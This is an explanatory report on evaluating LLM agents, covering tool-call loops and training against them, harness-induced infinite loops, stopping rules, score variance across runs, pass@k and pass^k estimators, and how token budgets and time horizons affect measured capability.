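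Most summaries do only a little harm. A second paper by the same group, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), examined 197 summaries and continued each run to the end nine times with the summary and nine times without. In 151 cases the summary lengthened the rest of the run on average, well above the half expected by chance. But only 12 summaries added more than five steps, and only 11 lowered the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Many of the extra steps were probably attempts to recover lost information. An agent that looks up a customer number again after it has dropped out of the context is looping by the exact definition, but it may have no better option.

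These limits are also far lower than those of most commercial harnesses.

### Whether loops cause failure

Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models with summaries, Chen and colleagues found that 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without loops. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%.

A loop could cause a failure by using up rounds the agent needs. But a hard task could also cause both, because an agent that can't find the answer keeps working longer and has more chances to repeat a call. Qwen3-8B's looping runs had 10.5 more actions than its other runs, and only about 6.5 of those were looping actions, so the looping runs would have been about four actions longer even without the repeats.

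Repeated calls that return new results are also associated with failure. In Qwen3-8B's runs with the full history, the odds of failure were 1.6 times as high on tasks with a loop and 2.0 times as high on tasks where the agent repeated a call and got a different result. Because those repeated calls gave the agent new information, wasted steps can't fully explain the association between repetition and failure.

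A better test is to reduce the loops and see whether success rises. Chen and colleagues trained models to avoid loops and got these results on CodeGym with summaries.

| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% |

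Qwen3-8B failed 84.9% of looping runs and 67.7% of the others, a gap of 17.2 points. If loops caused the whole gap, removing them from 51.2% of runs should have raised success by about 8.8 points, but success rose by only 0.8. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation gives an expected gain of 7.1 points, and the actual gain was 7.2.

The result for the 14B model fits the idea that loops cause failures, but another experiment is evidence against it. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model on examples from the 8B model's runs, its loop rate fell further, to 9.3%, but its success rate stayed at about 44%. Conversely, training Qwen3-8B only on examples from other benchmarks raised its success rate on CodeGym to 31.3% but barely changed its loop rate, which was 55.3%.

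The gains in the larger models may therefore come partly from something else they learned. Loops probably do cause some failures, especially when the limit on rounds is tight, but for Qwen3-8B they seem to be mostly a symptom. They still used a lot of compute. Training cut the model's average run from 15.0 steps to 4.7 and nearly halved its token use without reducing its success.

### Training against loops, and why blocking wasn't enough

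DeLoop, the training method, takes its examples from the agent's own runs:

1. A program finds each looping action.
2. It looks for the first later action in the same run that is neither a loop nor the same call.
3. It pairs the two actions with the history that preceded the loop, and marks the later action as preferred.
4. The model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred action more likely relative to the rejected one.

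In the server example, the repeated search is the rejected action and marking the server is the preferred one. Nobody has to label the examples or know whether the run succeeded. Of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from failed runs.

The pairs mainly taught the model what to avoid. Chen and colleagues tested the model on 250 histories that ended just before a loop. Training lowered the share of repeated calls from 15.6% to 6.0%, but the model didn't choose the recorded way out any more often. Instead, it submitted a final answer in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%. This helps explain why the 8B model's runs became much shorter without becoming more successful.

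A simpler remedy is for the harness to refuse repeated calls. Chen and colleagues tried this with a blocker that returned the earlier result and a warning. It cut the loop rate among executed calls to 5.7%, but the model still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Training reduced that share to 13.6%.

The blocker acts only after the model has written the call, so it doesn't change how likely the model is to write it, and the warning often had no effect. Each refused call still uses up a round, so the average run had 14.7 steps, almost as many as before, and success stayed at about 25%.

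Blocking can also give the agent outdated information. In the six-step run above, a blocker of this kind would answer the last call with the first order list, in which `W-107` is still open. The agent might then try to cancel `W-107` again.

### Loops that come from the harness

Sometimes the harness, not the model, causes the repetition. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, found an example in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty reply, the harness adds the message "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. This cycle contains no tool calls, so a detector that compares them would miss it.

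Hou and colleagues define an infinite agentic loop as a path through the program that can keep triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective limit. Unlike a loop in a trajectory, it is a risk in the code and may never have occurred in practice.

Their tool, IAL-Scan, looks for such paths without running the agent:

1. It translates the code into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits. This includes connections that eight popular agent frameworks create behind the scenes.
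2. It links these elements in a graph and finds the cycles.
3. It keeps cycles that can repeatedly make costly calls or add to stored data, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A limit on an inner agent doesn't count if an outer loop can restart that agent forever.
4. GPT-5.5 removes likely false alarms, and people review the rest.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public repositories. The first three steps produced 340 candidates, and GPT-5.5 reduced them to 74. Two of the researchers read the code for each and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The most common patterns were unlimited retries (17 cases), unlimited tool use (16), and unlimited conversations between agents (14). In the six false alarms, a limit existed somewhere the program couldn't interpret, such as a framework's default settings.

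The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the repositories, but the true share is probably higher. IAL-Scan can't analyse every kind of code, and Hou and colleagues found seven more cases when they checked the alerts of two other methods. The filtering results also vary between runs, with GPT-5.5 keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases in two further runs.

### When to stop a run

No detector catches every loop, so a harness also needs a fixed limit on rounds, time or spending. A detector can flag a loop before that limit is reached, but ending the run at the first alarm is risky because many agents recover. When Chen and colleagues ended Qwen3-8B's runs as soon as a detector flagged the agent as stuck, the success rate fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. When they reminded the model instead, the rate was 23.7%. Both differences could be due to chance, but ending a run early can't make it succeed.

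Many harnesses therefore respond in stages. OpenDev skips the repeated call and warns the model. If the model makes the same call again, OpenDev pauses and asks the user whether to continue. Bui explains that a model can ignore a warning but can't get past a pause. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) adds a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight that fail in the same way. OpenRouter cautions that if a harness blocks calls but never stops the run, a model can retry forever.

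A reminder can end a loop without completing the task. In *RADAgent*, Guo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used a 30-billion-parameter open model to run a 16-step genetics workflow. When the model kept repeating a call, the harness sent a reminder to stop using tools and write its report. This ended 12 of 14 loops, but the workflow step succeeded in only 8 of those 12 cases.

An agent can also get stuck after it has done the work. Guo, Reddy and colleagues found six cases in which the model reached its limit of 200 calls although the correct files were already on the disk. An evaluator should therefore check the environment state before counting a stopped run as a failure.

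Stopping rules should be the same for every agent in a comparison, and the log should record which rule ended each run. Some ways of handling a loop are unsuitable for testing a single model. OpenRouter, for example, can use a stronger model for the next round, and any success after that is partly due to the stronger model.

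## Token budgets and repeated runs

An agent's score can vary with chance and with the token budget, the limit at which the harness stops a run. But many published scores come from one run of each task at one budget. Such a score doesn't show how often the agent would repeat its successes, or how many of the failed tasks it would have completed with more tokens.

### How much scores vary between runs

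*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two random sampling settings. It ran each combination of model, harness and setting ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within each combination, the best of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the worst.

Scores varied at least as much at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely token, as they did with random sampling. Rounding and the way providers batch requests still cause tiny numerical differences, and two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

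Single-run scores in these results typically have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 2.1. If a developer edits a prompt and the score rises by three points, the rise may therefore be due to chance. The developer would need about nine runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points.

### pass@k and pass^k

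An average also doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent runs of a task succeeds. pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the probability that all $k$ succeed. Evaluators average both over the tasks in a benchmark. pass@k suits tasks such as coding, where a test can pick out a successful attempt, while pass^k suits customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and the company needs every attempt to succeed.

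If an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the unbiased estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Each formula counts groups of $k$ runs. Suppose an agent passes three of five runs and $k$ is 2. The five runs form ten pairs. Three contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.3, and one contains two failures, so pass@2 is 0.9.

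A common shortcut for pass^k is to raise the observed success rate to the power $k$. For a task that the agent passes in 3 of 5 runs, this gives a pass^2 of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, while the unbiased estimate is 0.3. The shortcut is too high on average because overestimating the success rate raises the result by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. The gap can be substantial when $k$ is large. A task that the agent passes in 19 of 20 runs gets a pass^20 of $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ from the shortcut, but 0 from the unbiased estimator.

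Two agents can both average 50% if agent A always solves the same half of the tasks and agent B solves each task in half of its runs.

| Agent | Average score | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

A company could give agent A the tasks it handles and leave the rest to people. Agent B is useful only if something can check its work and undo its failures.

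Real agents are more consistent on some tasks than on others. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o passed about 61% of single runs, and its pass^8, the chance of passing the same task in all eight runs, was about 25%. If it had a 61% chance of passing every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time.

### Twenty runs of each business task

ThinkingBox is a Microsoft test environment that uses end-state grading. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The run passes only if the booking contains the preference, the support ticket has the right resolution, and the agent has told the guest that the hotel can't guarantee the room.

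In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used ThinkingBox to run 18 models on 507 tasks from five fictional companies, including a shop, a hotel chain and an insurer. Each model attempted every task 20 times, starting each time from a fresh copy of the records. For 30 tasks, a judge model also checked the closing message.

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 of the models and found that 81% had ended normally after at least one call that changed data. A grader that checked only for a completed conversation and an attempted change, without grading the records, would have passed those runs.

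| Model | Average of single runs | Tasks passed at least once in 20 runs (pass@20) | Tasks passed in all 20 runs (pass^20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 resemble agents A and B. Their average scores are too close to tell apart, but Opus passed 241 tasks on every run and failed 106 on every run, compared with 128 and 45 for GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average score and second on consistency. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, but only 68 on every run.

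The last column uses the unbiased estimate for every model. Li and colleagues publish higher figures for most of them, such as 30.6% for GPT-5.4, because they use the shortcut. Their figure for Claude Opus 5 matches the unbiased estimate, so it isn't comparable with the others in their table.

pass^20 also magnifies faults in the test. If a network error or a confused simulated user ruins 2% of runs, the average falls by at most two points, but a perfect agent would pass all 20 runs on only 67% of tasks. ThinkingBox counts system errors as failures, and a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the user. In an audit, two judge models flagged 10.4% of the user's replies to GPT-5.4 as unsupported or contradictory, compared with 1.7% of its replies to Opus 5. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked, and many conversations contained no such replies, but the simulated user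 may explain part of the gap in consistency.

The Claude and GPT models in the table also ran at medium reasoning effort, with at most 4,096 output tokens per round. They might have scored higher with looser limits.

### What a larger token budget changes

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, examines how scores change with the number of tokens a run may use. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two software engineering benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, results improved by about 22% with a budget of up to 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

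*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the study, compares these budgets with the ones other evaluators typically use. The table shows how much six models from 2025 and early 2026 gained on average beyond the typical budget or, where typical budgets vary, beyond the top of their range.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Further gain, in percentage points |
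|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The 25% gain on software engineering therefore matters mainly to evaluators who use the low end of the published range, because these agents had little left to gain at the high end. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks, because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems, so each one changes the score by more than eight percentage points.

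A single set of long runs is enough to draw the whole curve. Let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens that run $i$ had used when it first submitted a correct answer, and treat it as infinite if the run never did. The score at budget $t$ is then the share of the $N$ runs that had succeeded by that point:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\kappa_i \le t].$$

This curve can never fall, so it can't show an agent replacing a right answer with a wrong one. That matters because each run could submit up to 999 answers and needed only one to be correct. In half of the runs, the agent also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the score by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. Scores on most of the benchmarks were lower when only the first or the last answer counted, and those scores are closer to what a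 user who receives just one answer would see.

An evaluator can also divide the same tokens among several shorter runs. On Terminal-Bench, a single run with 10 million tokens solved 65.7% of the tasks on average, while ten runs with 1 million tokens each solved 72.0% of the tasks at least once. On FrontierMath, though, the three newest models did worse when their budget was split. Comparing one agent's pass@10 with another's single-run score is unfair unless both agents had the same total budget.

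### Time horizons and long tasks

An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it has a given chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. Evaluators measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. They fit a curve to the agent's success rates on tasks of different lengths and find the length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. An agent with an 80% horizon of two hours succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

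AISI estimates that the leading models' 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks rises from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The best-known horizon figures come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues) reports that METR's estimate for the leading models grew from four seconds in 2019 to more than sixteen hours in 2026. METR's figures are 50% horizons, which are always longer than 80% horizons for the same agent and tasks, so they aren't comparable with AISI's.

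A token cap lowers an agent's estimated time horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI measured the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, and found that token use grew with human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. If an agent needs a million tokens for each hour of human work, a cap of 2.5 million is enough for a one-hour task but ends every run on a three-hour task before the agent can finish. The evaluator then records only failures on the longer tasks, so the estimated horizon stays low however able the agent is.

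But the token budget wasn't the only limit. By AISI's formula, 20 times as many tokens should be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. Many of the longer tasks were probably too hard for the agents, or took them far more tokens than the successful run that used the fewest.

The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. For models released over the past year, the time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose about 60% more steeply when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

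Evaluations with a low token cap can underestimate dangerous abilities. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which many attackers could afford. Another AISI test simulates an attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

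A large token budget doesn't guarantee success. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), the average run used 9.8 million tokens, cost $10.80 and lasted 89 minutes, but the 17 models passed only 6.4% of the tasks on average. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would have stopped a typical run after about a quarter of its tokens, and the evaluator would not have known which failures the cap caused.

### Why the costliest runs can still be the worst

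These gains need not conflict with Bai and colleagues' finding that runs of a task that used more tokens were no more accurate than those that used fewer. The evaluator sets the token cap, but how much of it a run uses depends on the agent and rises when the task is hard or the run goes badly.

Suppose an agent attempts one task ten times with a cap of 5 million tokens.

| Runs | Tokens used | Result | Result with a cap of 2 million |
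|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 million | Success | Success |
| 3 | 3 million | Success | Failure |
| 3 | 5 million | Failure | Failure |

The runs that use the fewest tokens all succeed, and those that use the most all fail. Yet lowering the cap to 2 million tokens would cut the success rate from 70% to 40%. An evaluator therefore can't determine the effect of a different cap by comparing runs under one cap.

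Reasoning effort is a separate setting that controls how much a model thinks before each reply. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In 36 cases, they compared two levels of effort with the same model, harness and benchmark. The higher level gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 cases and higher accuracy in 15. In their summary, they write that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which is too strong because the 21 cases include ties.

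The comparison covered only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini, which are far behind current models. For the Claude models, high effort meant 4,096 reasoning tokens and the alternative was none. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 in each round. Some benchmarks are also small. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, so each task is worth two points. The results are good evidence that more reasoning didn't reliably help these four models, but they only weakly suggest that it harmed them.

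### What a report should state

A reader can interpret an agent's score only with the conditions that produced it.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Harness | Its version, the tools, how it shortens long histories, and how it treats malformed calls; also the exact model and the dates of the runs |
| Budget | Every limit on tokens, rounds, time and spending; the reasoning effort; how many answers the agent may submit and what feedback it gets |
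| Number of runs | Runs per task, the margin of error, and the estimator used for pass@k or pass^k |
| Score curve | The success rate at several budgets, and whether it is still rising at the largest |
| Cost | Tokens of each kind and the total price, including failed runs |
| Stopping reasons | The share of runs that ended with a finished answer, at each limit, at a loop detector, or with a system error |

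The choice of harness and model can change the cost far more than the score. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 to test Claude Sonnet 4 in one harness and $171 to test GPT-5 in another, and the scores differed by two points. They also found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, so the date of each run matters.

Plotting the cost per success against the token budget can help evaluators choose a budget. AISI and Irregular found that this cost first falls as the budget grows, because more runs get far enough to succeed, and later rises, because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a company that wants cheap results, but an evaluator who wants to know the most an agent can do needs a larger one.

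The reason a run stopped shows whether a larger token budget is likely to help. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs with feedback, agents failed about a third of the time on both Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the failed runs ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 1% did, and the harness stopped the rest because the agent kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer.
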